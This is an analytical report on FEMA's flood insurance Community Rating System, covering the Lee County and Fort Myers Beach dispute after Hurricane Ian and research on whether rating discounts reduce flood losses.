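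When FEMA announced its decision the following March, county officials said it had blindsided them. The county manager, Dave Harner, told commissioners that FEMA had never emailed to say what the county must do to keep its rating, according to WGCU's *Lee government in a race to try to get decision reversed*. The county attorney, Richard Wesch, said more narrowly that FEMA had threatened to downgrade the county's rating only if it failed to answer a request for information.

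The letters partly contradict both men. In February 2023 FEMA had linked a retrograde to both poor enforcement and missing paperwork, and in December it had named the documents it wanted and the penalty. Harner had a better case on another point, because FEMA did not give the county a dated list of failings to correct until July 2024, after announcing the penalty.

### From a final decision to an extension

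FEMA telephoned the five communities at the end of March 2024 to say that they would all move to Class 10 on 1 October. Officials understood that they could not appeal. FEMA did not downgrade the county's other two cities, Sanibel and Fort Myers. "Last time I checked, we do not live in a dictatorship," Wesch said at a meeting on 2 April, where all five commissioners voted to fight the decision.

The next day, Florida's two senators and two of its House members wrote to the head of FEMA. Scott, Rubio and colleagues (2024) asked her to review the decision, keep the discounts and meet local leaders. They wrote about residents' living costs and did not dispute that people had rebuilt without permits. Scott sent three more letters by early May.

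On 8 April FEMA (2024) gave the county its reasons in writing. It cited a large amount of unpermitted work in the hazard area, missing permit records, and a failure to determine which buildings were substantially damaged and to keep records of those determinations. It gave the county 30 days to send new information or correct factual errors, and said it would then make a final decision. Within ten days of the calls, FEMA had opened a review that it had first ruled out. The communities had sent a joint letter on 5 April, but the county did not submit its full response until June, so new evidence about the houses can hardly explain the change. FEMA may have been responding to political pressure or have recognised that it needed a fairer procedure.

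Local officials criticised FEMA's methods and said they had already resolved most of the issues, according to Cape Coral Breeze's *Officials welcome FEMA’s decision to ‘pause’ action impacting flood insurance discounts* (2024). Lee County objected to treating debris at the kerb as a sign of structural damage. It had told residents to tear out wet drywall before mould spread, and some had used the free debris collection to clear their garages. The Town of Fort Myers Beach announced that FEMA had extended the deadline for all five communities from 9 May to 10 June.

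On 19 July FEMA (2024) told the county that it would not change its class "at this time". The county had sent permit information for 414 buildings, and FEMA's review of it was damning:

- Only 10% of the permit packages, about 41, were complete.
- Another 31%, about 128, were the subject of open code enforcement cases.
- FEMA put off the remaining 59%, about 244, to a future check.
- In 330 of the 414 packages, there were no permits for buildings with documented damage.

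Under the rating system's manual, which FEMA had quoted in December, a community that falls short of full compliance goes to Class 10. FEMA found that Lee County fell short but left it in Class 5. The county now faced probation as well as the loss of its discount if it did not correct its failings by 18 November. It had to submit a plan, assess all the repairs and construction in the hazard area since Ian, show that it was pursuing violations, and set up a process for the next flood. Harner called the decision "a positive step" and in effect an extension, according to SW Florida Business Today's *Lee County notified of FEMA decision to maintain Community Rating System classification*.

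### The outcome for each community

FEMA announced its decisions on 21 November 2024. The Village of Estero (2024) attributed its success to supplying documents for eight months. It said it had submitted a corrective plan and new procedures for substantial damage before the deadline.

| Community | Class before | Decision in November 2024 | Class afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unincorporated Lee County | 5 | Kept its discount | 5 in January 2025 |
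| Cape Coral | 5 | Kept its discount | 5 in January 2025 |
| Bonita Springs | 5 | Kept its discount | 5 in January 2025 |
| Estero | 6 | Kept its discount | 6 in January 2025 |
| Fort Myers Beach | 5 | Probation and loss of discount | 10 from April 2025, 5 from April 2026 |

The January 2025 classes come from WGCU's *After years of little help, Fort Myers residents will get steep discounts* (2025). They probably still applied in 2026, because a class renews each year unless FEMA acts, and because the interruption to the rating system that spring paused most changes.

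### Fort Myers Beach

Fort Myers Beach had the same deadline and also had to remove buildings that it should never have permitted in the hazard area. FEMA (2024) accepted the town's plan and its new process for future floods. But the town had not finished assessing its post-storm construction, could not show that it was pursuing every violation, and had not removed the buildings. FEMA put it on probation from 18 November 2024, with the usual $50 surcharge, and moved it to Class 10 from 1 April 2025. The town could not apply for a better class until November 2026 at the earliest, two years after probation began.

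FEMA soon shortened that wait. In April 2025 it told the town that probation would end that November and that the discount could return as early as 1 April 2026, according to Beach Talk Radio News' *FEMA To End Town Probation in November*. FEMA accepted that the town was dealing with the remaining structures through the courts, but the town first had to pass a community assistance visit.

FEMA and state staff toured the town on 15–17 July 2025 and gave it a list of 252 properties that needed to be corrected, documented or cleared of structures. Many of the problems were trailers, which the town had allowed as temporary homes and shops after the storm. The vice mayor had heard that 145 remained, according to Mayberg's *FEMA officials visit Fort Myers Beach, call for more corrective actions* (2025). Some trailer owners were still suing their insurers for the money to rebuild. The town hall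 had moved out of trailers in June to comply with FEMA's rules, according to the Town of Fort Myers Beach's *FMBeach Newsletter* (2025).

FEMA closed the visit in November and lifted Fort Myers Beach's probation. *Fort Myers Beach to be taken off FEMA probation* (Mayberg, 2025) reported that 81% of the 252 properties complied by then, which leaves about 48 that did not. The town had also begun giving waivers to trailer owners who could show they were working to rebuild. In December FEMA restored the town to Class 5. The town manager had expected Class 7 or 8 at best, according to WGCU's *Return of Class 5 flood insurance rating was a surprise* (2025). The nearby city of Fort Myers took much longer to recover. FEMA removed it from the rating system in 2017 and readmitted it a year later at Class 10, and the city did not regain even a 5% discount until 2020.

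### A reward used as a penalty

Frank analyzed FEMA data for E&E News and put the average discount in Lee County at about $370 a year per policy, more than seven times the probation surcharge. He estimated the countywide total for 2024 at $35 million to $40 million. Lee County's own figure for the unincorporated area alone is $14 million to $17 million a year.

The discount is meant as a reward, but after residents have had it for 17 years, as in unincorporated Lee County, losing it feels like a fine, and a much larger one than FEMA's surcharge. In the earlier example, a town has 10,000 policies and a 1% chance each year that FEMA both detects and penalises poor enforcement. The surcharge alone gives an expected penalty of $5,000 a year, and losing a $370 discount on each policy raises it to $42,000. This is still less than the $70,000 cost of another building inspector, but a council would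 have to take it seriously.

FEMA follows a lighter procedure for removing discounts than for adding a surcharge, even though losing the discount costs policyholders more. Before FEMA can add $50 to a premium, it must give the community at least 90 days' notice and a list of its violations. In Lee County, it announced the loss of the $370 discount by telephone and sent its findings afterwards. This helps explain why the county's complaint about fairness won support so quickly, even though its permit files were in poor order.

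The penalty is also poorly targeted. The discount is a percentage of the premium, so owners with the highest premiums lose the most, even if they made no unlawful repairs.

### Whether the threat worked

FEMA could argue that the threat achieved its purpose without costing most residents anything. Following more than a year of correspondence, the county produced records for 414 buildings in the two months after the April letter. Lee County now warns applicants that it may delay or reject a repair permit if the stated cost differs greatly from the flood insurance payout, which makes it harder to keep an estimate just below 50%. At a hurricane conference in May 2026, assistant county manager Glen Salyer cautioned officials from other places about unpermitted rebuilding, according to WGCU's *Lee County official shares insight from Ian at annual Governor's Hurricane Conference* (2026).

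But some of the improvements came before the threat. The county raised its repair rate to $85 in January 2024, and it had been opening cases against unpermitted work since the storm. Salyer also blamed a shortage of people, saying that even with every emergency contract activated "there's still not enough personnel to go around". Charging residents more for insurance will not help a community find scarce inspectors any faster. FEMA had offered to reimburse the cost of extra staff for up to 180 days, which would have ended around March 2023. The county said repair work surged around then because owners had finally received their money.

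A less flattering reading is that FEMA could not carry out its penalty against a large county with senators on its side. It moved its deadline from May to June and then to November, and it kept the discount in place after finding nine in ten of the permit packages incomplete. It did impose the penalty on Fort Myers Beach, but then cut short its own two-year bar and restored the full discount while dozens of properties still broke the rules. Local officials elsewhere could reasonably conclude that a community at risk of losing its discount can keep it with a plan, new procedures and the support of a member of Congress.

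On the evidence so far, the threat to remove the discounts improved paperwork and permit checks, but nobody has shown that it made many houses safer. To find out, inspectors could start with the roughly 244 buildings that FEMA left for a future check, comparing each building's flood insurance payout with its value before Ian and measuring the height of its floor. If most were damaged by less than half their value, or now stand at the required height, the county's failings were largely clerical and FEMA was right to relent. If many lost more than half their value and their owners rebuilt them at the old height, FEMA accepted documents and gave up its strongest penalty while those buildings still broke the rules.

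That would still not show whether the threat changed what owners built. For that, researchers would need to compare badly damaged houses repaired before April 2024 with similar houses repaired afterwards, and make the same comparison in places that Ian flooded but FEMA did not threaten. The second comparison is needed because owners who take longer to rebuild may be more likely to raise their houses anyway, for instance because they were waiting for a grant to pay for it. Researchers could also look at how the county closes the 128 or so open enforcement cases, since it can either issue a permit after the fact, which leaves the floor where it was, or make the owner raise the house.

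## Whether a good rating means a safer community

Lee County kept its Class 5 rating even though FEMA found that nine in ten of the permit packages it reviewed were incomplete. A good rating shows that a community has earned points, which doesn't necessarily mean that its houses are protected. A rating can differ from actual protection in four ways.

| How a rating can overstate safety | Example | What an observer might wrongly conclude |
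|---|---|---|
| The community had already done the work, or would have done it anyway | A riverside park that a city bought long before joining | The discount made the city safer |
| The work is easy but prevents little damage | A website explaining the flood maps | Houses will suffer less damage |
| The community recorded work that it did not do | A log of drain inspections that crews skipped | The drains are clear |
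| The community does not enforce the minimum rules | Lee County after Hurricane Ian | New and repaired houses stand at the required height |

Unlike the other examples, the riverside park does keep houses out of the floodplain, but it is a mistake to credit the rating system for that.

### Work that came before the discount

Two towns can each earn 1,050 points, which puts them in Class 8 and gives their residents a 10% discount, after doing different amounts of new work. One may already have had enough open land and drainage rules to earn all 1,050 points when it applied. The other may have had 700 points' worth and done new work for the remaining 350. The discount can then have caused at most 350 points of work in the second town and none in the first.

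*An Assessment of the National Flood Insurance Program's (NFIP) Community Rating System*, a conference paper, drew on interviews with a few coordinators. Some described the first situation, saying they had joined because the creditable work was already in place and they only had to report it. In *Participation and non-participation in FEMA's Community Rating System (CRS) program*, Sadiq, Tyler and Noonan (2020) reported telephone interviews with 100 coordinators, of whom only one mentioned existing work as a reason for joining and three as a reason for staying. But the interviewers asked about motives, not about what the community would have done without a discount. A coordinator who joined for the lower premiums and then claimed points for an old park would have answered "lower premiums". That was the most common answer, with 36 mentions as a reason for joining and 58 as a reason for staying.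 Only six coordinators said they had joined to address flood risk or reduce losses.

Jon Nelson, then a doctoral student at Brown University, interviewed municipal officials in Rhode Island and concluded that the rating system was rewarding communities without changing what they did, according to Scientific American's *Cities ‘Game’ Federal Program Meant to Reduce Flood Risk* (2021). Member communities were no more likely than others to take steps such as buying open land to absorb floodwater. Residents did not know about the discounts, so they had not pressed their councils to join. Nelson suggested that FEMA offer technical help instead of discounts.

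Rhode Island has only 39 cities and towns, so a comparison of members and non-members there could easily miss a moderate difference. Nelson also relied on officials' accounts and focused mainly on adaptation to sea-level rise, while the rating system also rewards work on drains, flood warnings and building rules. His interviews are a good reason to doubt that the discount changes much, but they can't show how small its effect is nationally.

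National data show that scores do change, at least after floods. *Community responses to flooding in risk mitigation actions* (Liao, Sølvsten and Whitlock, 2025, Journal of Risk and Insurance) tracked communities' scores from 1998 to 2019 and found a significant increase in flood protection work after floods. In Resources for the Future's *Community Responses to Flooding Are Significant but Not Sufficient*, Liao said that damaged communities routinely act even when the measures are costly or politically difficult.

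The increase after a flood is evidence that ratings reflect more than old parks and ordinances, but it is weaker evidence that the discount prompts communities to do more. The same discount was available before the flood, so the flood must have prompted the extra work, though the discount may have influenced which measures the community chose. Some of the increase could also come from better records, if a town hires floodplain staff after a disaster.

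Federal grants seem to make little difference to how much credit communities earn. In *Does federal flood hazard mitigation assistance affect community rating system participation?*, Frimpong, Reilly and Niemeier (2022) found that grants for reducing flood risk before a disaster did not appear to have a significant effect on credit between 2010 and 2015. A study covering so few years could miss an association as small as the 68 points that Brent and colleagues found over a longer period. Frimpong and colleagues also found that a community's past participation influenced its current participation, as one would expect if much of the credit comes from land and rules that stay in place for decades.

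### Planning staff and paperwork

Nelson thought the size of a town's planning office was the main influence on whether it joined. "You either need to be big or you need to be rich," he said, because a small town with one planner cannot handle the documents unless it can afford a consultant.

Sadiq and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed floodplain managers in 100 communities outside the rating system. They had matched these communities to the 100 members on flood risk, income, house values, population density and other characteristics.

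| Reason for not joining | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too few resources | 36 |
| – of which staff | 17 |
| – of which time | 8 |
| – of which funding | 4 |
| – of which resources in general | 7 |
| Costs, usually because they outweighed the benefits | 12 |
| Paperwork and complexity | 7 |
| No real benefit | 4 |
| Political reasons | 3 |

The matching makes it less likely that the non-members were short of staff merely because they were poorer or more sparsely populated. But it also limits the study to communities that might plausibly have joined, which leaves out the thousands of villages that would never consider it. The interviews with non-members averaged about 15 minutes, and the interviewers typed notes instead of making recordings.

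Joining doesn't end the difficulty. The staff shortages that GAO found in member communities also affected the rating system's paperwork, Scientific American reported.

A town without a rating may therefore be as well protected as a Class 7 city but have no one to document it. Nelson said some communities outside the system were "doing great things". Comparisons of rated and unrated places partly reflect differences in the capacity of their planning departments.

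### Easy points

The Wharton Risk Management and Decision Processes Center concluded in 2016 that most communities "undertake only those activities that are fairly easy to undertake", according to Scientific American. Sadiq and colleagues reproduced FEMA's figures from the 2017 rulebook, which show the activities communities had credit for.

| Activity | Maximum points | Share of members with credit |
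|---|---|---|
| Stricter building rules | 2,042 | 100% |
| Outreach projects | 350 | 93% |
| Keeping land open | 2,020 | 89% |
| Telling people what the flood maps show | 90 | 85% |
| Maintaining drains | 570 | 43% |
| Buying out or moving buildings | 2,250 | 28% |
| Protecting existing buildings | 1,600 | 13% |

The two activities at the bottom of the table are the ones that Environmental Defense Fund's *FEMA’s Community Rating System is Crucial in Mitigating Flood Damages* associates with 20–30% fewer damage claims. Even the low shares in the table may overstate how much communities do, because a community can earn credit for doing very little. St. Augustine earned three of a possible 2,250 points for buying out or moving buildings. But a town that never built on its floodplain has nothing to buy out, so low uptake does not always mean that officials avoided the hard work.

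Better evidence comes from scores near the class thresholds. If communities ignored the discount, about as many would score 980 points as 1,020. If some aim for a bigger discount, fewer should score just below 1,000 and more just above it. Sadiq and Noonan (2015), in *Local capacity and resilience to flooding*, found this pattern in national data from 2013, clearly at the thresholds for Class 8 and Class 7. The paper is inconsistent about the better classes, which had too few communities for a reliable test.

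The clustering counts against the strongest version of Nelson's claim, because at least some communities respond to the discount. To see how they respond, Sadiq and Noonan then separated points for public information, such as leaflets, websites and advice, from points for everything else.

| Threshold | Share of points from work other than public information, just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
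| 1,000 points (Class 8) | 90% | 65% |
| 1,500 points (Class 7) | 77% | 68% |

A community just below 1,000 points had about 100 points for public information, while one just above had about 350. This suggests that communities close to a bigger discount used leaflets and websites to reach it. The smaller drop at 1,500 points was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

The communities just above 1,000 points also had lower property values and population densities than those just below, and probably somewhat lower flood risk. The larger discount therefore went to places with less to lose in a flood. By contrast, communities just above 1,500 points had higher incomes, more valuable homes and bigger local governments than those just below, with no significant difference in flood risk.

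These estimates come from communities within roughly 25 points of each threshold, and some look unstable. They imply a median home value, in 1990 prices, of about $35,000 just below 1,500 points and $140,000 just below 1,000. A gap that large probably means that a few unusual communities strongly influenced the results. Sadiq and Noonan got similar results with wider and narrower ranges and found no jumps at scores without a threshold, so the drop in the share at 1,000 points is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

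Even communities just above 1,000 points earned about two-thirds of their credit from work other than public information. Public information is also useful, since a family that buys insurance after reading a leaflet can afford repairs, though the leaflet doesn't reduce the flooding. The clustering doesn't show that communities did anything new, because a coordinator who is 30 points short can either start an outreach project or find the paperwork for letters the town already sends.

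Many towns may be right to stop at the cheap points. Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Community Rating System* warns that few activities, if any, will save as much in premiums as they cost, and advises communities to choose the work that best suits their local problems, whether or not it earns credit. In a city with as many policies as Virginia Beach, the savings may match or exceed the cost, but they go to residents, while the city pays for the work.

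### Work that exists only on paper

Suppose a city earns credit for inspecting its drainage channels four times a year. Its log shows four inspections, but the crew did only one. A reviewer who relies on the log will give full credit, and the city can renew its class each year by sending in another log. The annual check is poor at detecting false documents, though it is good at finding missing ones.

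The contractor's dual role may have made this harder to catch. The Insurance Services Office both helped communities apply and assessed how much credit they deserved, according to Sadiq, Tyler and colleagues in *A Review of the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Community Rating System Program*. A reviewer may be slow to find fault with an application that a colleague helped prepare, although FEMA checked the contractor's findings before setting a community's class.

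St. Augustine received credit for open land that did not exist because some land was counted twice, apparently through an honest mistake. At the 2019 multiplier of 1.25, the 199 points that the contractor removed in 2025 would have been worth about 250, or half a class. Without them the city would have had roughly 2,775 points in 2019 and still been in Class 5, so the error probably cost other policyholders nothing. The 2025 review caught the error, but it came six years after the previous review.

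One corrected inventory is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. Sadiq and Noonan took the verified scores as given, and the interviews with coordinators did not test whether communities had done the work they reported. It is reasonable to suspect that records are inflated, but this evidence does not measure how often. An auditor could measure it by inspecting the drains and parcels of land in a random sample of credited work.

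### Good ratings with weak enforcement

A community must have complied fully with the minimum rules for at least a year before it can join the Community Rating System. After that, its rating may no longer reflect how well it enforces those rules, because the contractor's reviews are separate from FEMA's compliance audits, and many communities go years without an audit.

Weak enforcement also undermines some of the points. Every member has credit for stricter building rules, but these rules protect a house only if someone enforces them. Suppose the town with the new house by the river earns points for requiring floors at 105 feet, a foot above the base flood elevation. If the building inspector accepts a floor at 103 feet, the owner still gets the discount even though the house is two feet below the required height.

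Lee County shows that this can happen in a large county with a good class, but not how common it is, because FEMA singled out the county after a disaster and a great deal of unpermitted work. GAO found staff shortages in eight of the 19 member communities it visited, which suggests strain but doesn't prove violations. FEMA could get closer to an answer by comparing its records of buildings that appear to break the rules with its list of rated communities, to see whether violations are rarer in the better classes.

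### The case for rewarding old work and good records

Paying communities only for new work would be worse in some ways than also paying for work they have already done, even though the latter looks wasteful. A town that had kept its floodplain empty for 50 years would get nothing, while a neighbour that had filled its floodplain with houses could earn points for buying them back. Towns that expected to join would also have a reason to postpone projects until they had joined.

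Continuing credit also gives each new council a reason to keep the park. *What are the savings?* (Atreya, Michael-Kerjan and Czajkowski, 2015) found that 99% of members stayed in the rating system from one year to the next. Between 1998 and 2012, the average number of credited activities per member rose from 10 to 12, out of a possible 18. In Sadiq and colleagues' interviews, one coordinator said that leaving would be too big a political scandal, and another said that membership forced the community to be consistent. High retention doesn't prove that the discount sustains the work, since a community that would do the work anyway also has no reason to leave. But it suggests that few councils join for the discount and then let their programme lapse entirely.

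Relying on records is also practical, because two reviewers can agree on whether a town has an elevation certificate for a house or a deed that keeps a field open. They are much less likely to agree on how much safer the town has become, and a city that lost a 25% discount because of one reviewer's judgement could fairly complain. But officials will favour work that leaves a neat record. FEMA could reduce that problem without asking reviewers for more judgement by giving fewer points for leaflets and inspecting more of the physical work.

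Nelson's own interviews contain perhaps the best argument for the discount. Some planners told him it gave them "leverage against developers", because they could say that building in the floodplain would cost the community its discount. When a planner stops a project this way, the land stays empty, and that would not count as a new flood protection measure, so Nelson's comparison of members and non-members could have missed it. The planners may have been exaggerating, since a single development would rarely lose a community enough points to change its class unless it was already close to a threshold. But a developer, or a council member under pressure to approve the project, may not know that.

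## What the rules and ratings have done to flood losses

The best evidence on the flood programme's minimum building rules comes from Florida, where developed land grew about 2.6 times in the four decades after the programme arrived. *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) uses that growth to estimate how much the rules reduce damage to new houses and how much construction they push onto safer land.

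### Damage to raised houses

Houses in the hazard area had to meet the building standards only if they were built after their community joined the programme. Ostriker and Russo compared houses built just before and just after joining, within the same neighbourhoods, using federal policies and claims from 2010 to 2018. About 90% of the later houses had floors above today's base flood elevation, compared with about 60% of the earlier ones, and their yearly claims payments were $1.60 lower for every $1,000 of cover. On a house with $250,000 of cover, that is $400 a year, or a present value of $8,000 at the 5% discount rate they used.

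This average includes many houses that builders would have put high enough anyway, mostly where floodwater is shallow enough for an ordinary foundation to clear it. By one estimate, about 27 in every 100 houses were built high enough only because of the rule. If the whole saving came from those houses, each would save about $1,500 a year.

Builders could have biased the comparison by rushing to finish low houses before the rules began, but Ostriker and Russo found no sign of this. Their results were similar when they used houses outside the hazard area, which did not have to be raised, as a comparison group. The evidence covers only insured houses. About 10% of the later houses are still below today's base flood elevation, and the evidence can't show how many of those are unlawful.

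Buyers paid no more for the safer houses, even though insurance premiums reflected about three-quarters of the reduction in risk. A developer who raised a house voluntarily would therefore have struggled to recover the cost, which is a strong argument for requiring elevation.

### Building on risky land

Ostriker and Russo used FEMA's first flood maps to test whether the rules also keep houses off risky land. Engineers drew these maps from contour lines that could be wrong by several feet, and in flat country a small error in height moves the edge of the mapped floodplain a long way. Land just inside the line was therefore much like land just outside it, and in the 1970s builders had developed both sides about equally.

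The researchers digitised 120 map panels from parts of 11 counties and compared 30-metre squares of land within 2,000 feet of the hazard area's boundary. By 2016, squares just inside the hazard area were 4.2 percentage points less likely to be developed than squares just outside. This difference equals 9% of the level of development just outside and 18% of the new development there since 1980.

Current maps would have exaggerated the difference. An owner whose house is in the hazard area can ask FEMA to correct the boundary, or can raise the land with earth to get the property out of the area, while the owner of an empty field has less reason to do either. Ostriker and Russo found in *The Shape of Regulation* (2025) that the edges of Florida's regulated areas became more irregular over 40 years, mainly in heavily developed places, and that changes in risk from adaptation did not explain this.

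Even with the original maps, the difference in building between the two sides of the floodplain boundary overstates the fall in floodplain building, because a house built outside the floodplain instead of inside it lowers one count and raises the other. Suppose builders would have put up 100 houses on each side, and the rules shift five of them out of the floodplain. The counts become 95 and 105, a difference of ten, although floodplain building fell by five.

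Ostriker and Russo dealt with this by modelling where people would have built and bought homes without the rules, using flood risk estimates from the First Street Foundation, a research nonprofit. In the model, the rules cut expected flood damage to new housing by 60%. About a quarter of the reduction comes from building in safer places, and the rest comes from raising houses still built in riskier ones.

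These are predictions, not measured losses, and they assume that no builder would have raised a house unless required to. If some builders in the riskiest spots would have done so anyway, less of the reduction in losses is due to the rules.

It is harder to tell whether federal insurance drew people into floodplains. Owners on both sides of the floodplain line could buy it, so if it encouraged building near water generally, both sides would have grown and the gap between them would look the same. Researchers could measure that effect by comparing floodplains in towns that joined the program early with those in similar towns that joined late.

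The Florida model can be used to estimate how much extra floodplain building would cancel the benefit of the rules. If the rules leave new houses with 40% of the damage they would otherwise suffer, the programme would have to increase building to two and a half times what it would have been without the programme before total damage was as high. This estimate assumes that the extra houses are about as risky as the others and that communities enforce the rules on them. It also leaves out older houses, which the rules barely affect until a flood or a renovation triggers the 50% test. Cheap insurance may have kept people in those houses for longer.

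The rules are also expensive. Ostriker and Russo estimated that raising a house adds 25% to the cost of building it. They concluded that the rules reduce total damage by roughly the right amount but achieve at most a tenth of the possible net benefit, because the same requirement applies across the whole hazard area. This means expensive work on houses in the safer parts, while too many people can still build in the most dangerous parts. They estimated that a charge equal to each house's expected flood damage would be worth more than $2,700 per new house.

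### Claims in rated communities

Studies of the Community Rating System mostly compare members with non-members. Their estimates range from no clear effect to a reduction in losses of more than 40%.

Highfield and Brody produced the highest of the recent national estimates in 2017. They compared communities in the rating system with similar ones outside it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Studies from Texas A&M University Update Current Data on Disaster Risk Reduction*. Their 40% figure is for county-level losses, an imprecise measure because one county can contain both rated and unrated communities.

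Using nationwide data on claims, policies and ratings from 1998 to 2020, Gourevitch and Pinter found in *Federal incentives for community-level climate adaptation* (2023) that claims fell roughly in proportion to the discount. Their 2022 summary of the work gave the example of Class 7 communities, which had 18% lower claims than unrated ones and received a 15% discount. On these figures, FEMA has set the discounts at about the right level.

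They also added up the totals for the whole period, and the published figures differ a little from the preliminary ones.

| 1998 to 2020 | Claims avoided | Discounts given | Avoided claims per $1 of discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 summary | $10.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $1.01 |
| 2023 paper | $11.4 billion | $12.1 billion | $0.94 |

The revision moves the result from just above break-even to just below it, a difference too small to matter given the uncertainty in the estimates. The timing of the savings matters more. In the 2022 summary, avoided claims exceeded discounts in only five years. Gourevitch and Pinter described these as the years of greatest flood damage but named only 2005, 2012 and 2017. Had the study ended in 2004, the rating system would have appeared to cost more than it saved.

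This is also not a full comparison of costs and benefits. Discounts move money between policyholders, so they don't measure what was spent on drains, buyouts and staff time, most of which never appears in FEMA's insurance accounts. Claims also miss the benefit to uninsured families whose houses stayed dry, because those families would not have filed a claim even if they had flooded. Gourevitch and Pinter said it was uncertain whether the rating system was the most cost-effective way to reduce flood losses, and cited earlier research that estimated a return of more than five to one on other FEMA mitigation grants.

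### Alabama and Mississippi

The most conservative estimates come from two states where few communities have ratings. *Flood Insurance and Claims* (Frimpong, Petrolia and colleagues, 2020) analysed claims from 1998 to 2014 and found a reduction only in Class 5, the best class in the data. In a 2019 working paper, Frimpong and colleagues found that claims in Class 5 communities were $125,000 a year lower than in unrated ones, or 5.8% of the average, with no significant effect in Classes 6 to 9.

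The pattern may arise because communities in the lower-rated classes earn the easy points and begin serious work only when they aim for Class 5. Frimpong and colleagues thought this possible and cited an earlier Florida study that found a similar pattern, with claims 7% to 9% lower in Class 5 communities.

But the Alabama and Mississippi data are too limited to be strong evidence. Only 43 of the 626 communities were in the rating system. The data contain 1,724 cases of a community having claims in a given year. Judging by the working paper's summary figures, only about 12 of those came from Class 5, so one unusual storm could change the result.

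The 5.8% may also be too low. Frimpong and colleagues divided the estimated saving of $125,000 by $2.1 million, the average total of claims in years when a community had any. But their method seems to estimate the saving across all years in which residents held policies, including the many with no claims. Claims averaged about $430,000 across all those years, which would make the reduction 29%, close to the 25% discount for Class 5.

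The earlier *Does the Community Rating System Work?* (Frimpong, Petrolia and Harri 2018) dropped communities with very few policies and matched members with similar non-members on characteristics such as terrain and income. Rated communities again had lower claims, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because there were so few members, this result is only weak evidence that the rating system has no effect.

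### Why the estimates disagree

Communities choose whether to join the Community Rating System, and members differ from other communities in ways that affect their losses. Members tend to have larger planning offices, which might have kept their losses lower even without a discount. Towns that flood often also have more reason to join, which makes the system look less effective than it is. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

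Another problem is that communities raise their scores after a flood, as Liao and colleagues found. Claims usually fall after an unusually bad year because the next year is likely to be closer to normal. A researcher who compared a town's claims before and after it improved its rating could mistake that fall for the effect of the rating.

Claims also depend on how many people have insurance. In the 2019 working paper, Class 5 communities had 57% more policies than unrated ones, after allowing for lasting differences between communities. The table shows how such an increase could hide a reduction in damage. It assumes that insurance pays for all the damage to an insured house.

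| A flood that reaches 1,000 houses | Unrated town | Class 5 town |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage per house | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Total damage | $50 million | $40 million |
| Insured houses | 200 | 314 |
| Total claims | $10 million | $12.6 million |

Damage is 20% lower in the rated town, yet its claims are about 26% higher. Frimpong and colleagues adjusted for the amount of insurance coverage in each community, which removes much of this problem. Studies that use estimates of all flood damage instead of insurance claims avoid it, which may be one reason some older studies of Florida and Texas counties found much larger effects.

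In *Exposing Disparities in Flood Adaptation for Equitable Future Interventions*, Cano Pecharroman and Hahn (2023) compared claims per policy in 14,729 zip codes, using a machine-learning model to allow for rainfall, flood risk, income, population and other differences. They reported that the rating system saves $5,000 to $15,000 per policy. That figure includes a correction of about $9,780, because they reasoned that member communities teach residents to claim successfully, which raises payments without raising damage. Without the correction, the range would run from roughly $4,800 in extra claims to $5,200 in savings. Whether the rating system appears to help or harm some communities therefore depends on how well they estimated the effect of this outreach.

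The estimated savings were also uneven. Populous communities saved about $4,000 more per policy than small ones. Among low-income communities, savings could be more than $6,000 higher in mostly white places than in mostly non-white ones. The correction should affect these gaps less, as long as outreach raises claims by a similar amount everywhere.

### Which activities reduce damage

A town's class depends on its total points across all activities, so two Class 7 towns can have earned their rating in very different ways. One may have raised flooded houses, while the other kept a marsh undeveloped and sent out leaflets. Estimates of how much each activity reduces losses are therefore more useful to a town deciding what to do than estimates for a whole class, but they are harder to get right.

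The largest reduction in claims that Gourevitch and Pinter found was the 20–30% already linked to buyouts and building protection. In their 2022 summary, many other activities had no discernible effect or seemed to increase claims. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. For example, a campaign to promote insurance should increase claims, and that increase is a success if it means more families can rebuild.

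Cano-Pecharroman and Hahn reached different conclusions in *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026), using a newer version of their machine-learning method. They estimated the savings from ten activities in metropolitan areas, including the following.

| Activity | Estimated saving per policyholder |
|---|---|
| Levees | Up to $20,000 |
| One-to-one advice on protecting a property | Tens of thousands of dollars |
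| Flood warning and response | Nearly $10,000 |
| State dam safety programmes | Under $7,000 |
| Stormwater controls | About $5,000 |
| Protecting existing buildings | Close to zero |
| Buying out or moving buildings | None |
| Keeping land open | None |

The disagreement over buyouts may come from what the researchers measured. If a flood caused $40,000 of damage to each of 100 insured houses, claims would total $4 million. If the city had bought out 20 of them beforehand, claims would total $3.2 million, but the average for the remaining owners would still be $40,000. Cano-Pecharroman and Hahn measured losses per household and acknowledged that a demolished building drops out of the calculation. Their result shows that buyouts do little for the neighbours, but buyouts could still greatly reduce total claims by removing the demolished houses.

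Their finding on open land is similarly limited because about 90% of communities in their data had credit for it, leaving few others for comparison. They suggested that much of the land was already absorbing floodwater before anyone protected it. In that case, the credit made no difference that year, though it may have kept developers from building houses there later. A 2013 study by Highfield and Brody did link open land to lower damage, along with extra floor height and the protection of existing buildings, but the results depended on how they set up the analysis.

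Some of the largest estimated savings are hard to believe. Advice helps only if the owner pays for a flood barrier or moves the boiler upstairs, so it would be surprising if advice alone saved about as much as a levee. Towns with enough staff to visit homes probably do other things well too. The estimate for flood warnings relies on 26 communities around just two cities, Lincoln, Nebraska, and Sacramento, California. Communities can get the dam safety credit only if their state has earned it first, so that estimate partly reflects other differences between states.

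### Better ways to measure the effect

Matching and machine learning can make rated and unrated communities comparable on anything researchers have data for, such as income and rainfall, but not on how diligent their floodplain administrators are, which no national dataset records. The Florida research on the minimum rules is more convincing because an imprecise line on an old map, rather than a town's own decision, determined which land had to meet the stricter rules.

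The rating system's 500-point thresholds don't offer the same opportunity, because some communities deliberately collect enough points to cross them. Even if none did, comparing communities just below and just above a threshold would show only the effect of a slightly larger discount, since a community with 980 points has done almost as much work as one with 1,020.

FEMA could create a much better test when it replaces the rating system. If it brought communities into the new version in stages and chose the order by lottery, researchers could compare the early and late groups without guessing why each town joined. They would need to wait for enough floods and compare damage to houses with similar depths of water outside.

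### From the average to a single community

Together, the studies make it likely that members of the rating system have lower flood losses on average. The difference is probably closer to their premium discounts than to 40%, and it is less clear how much of it the rating system caused.

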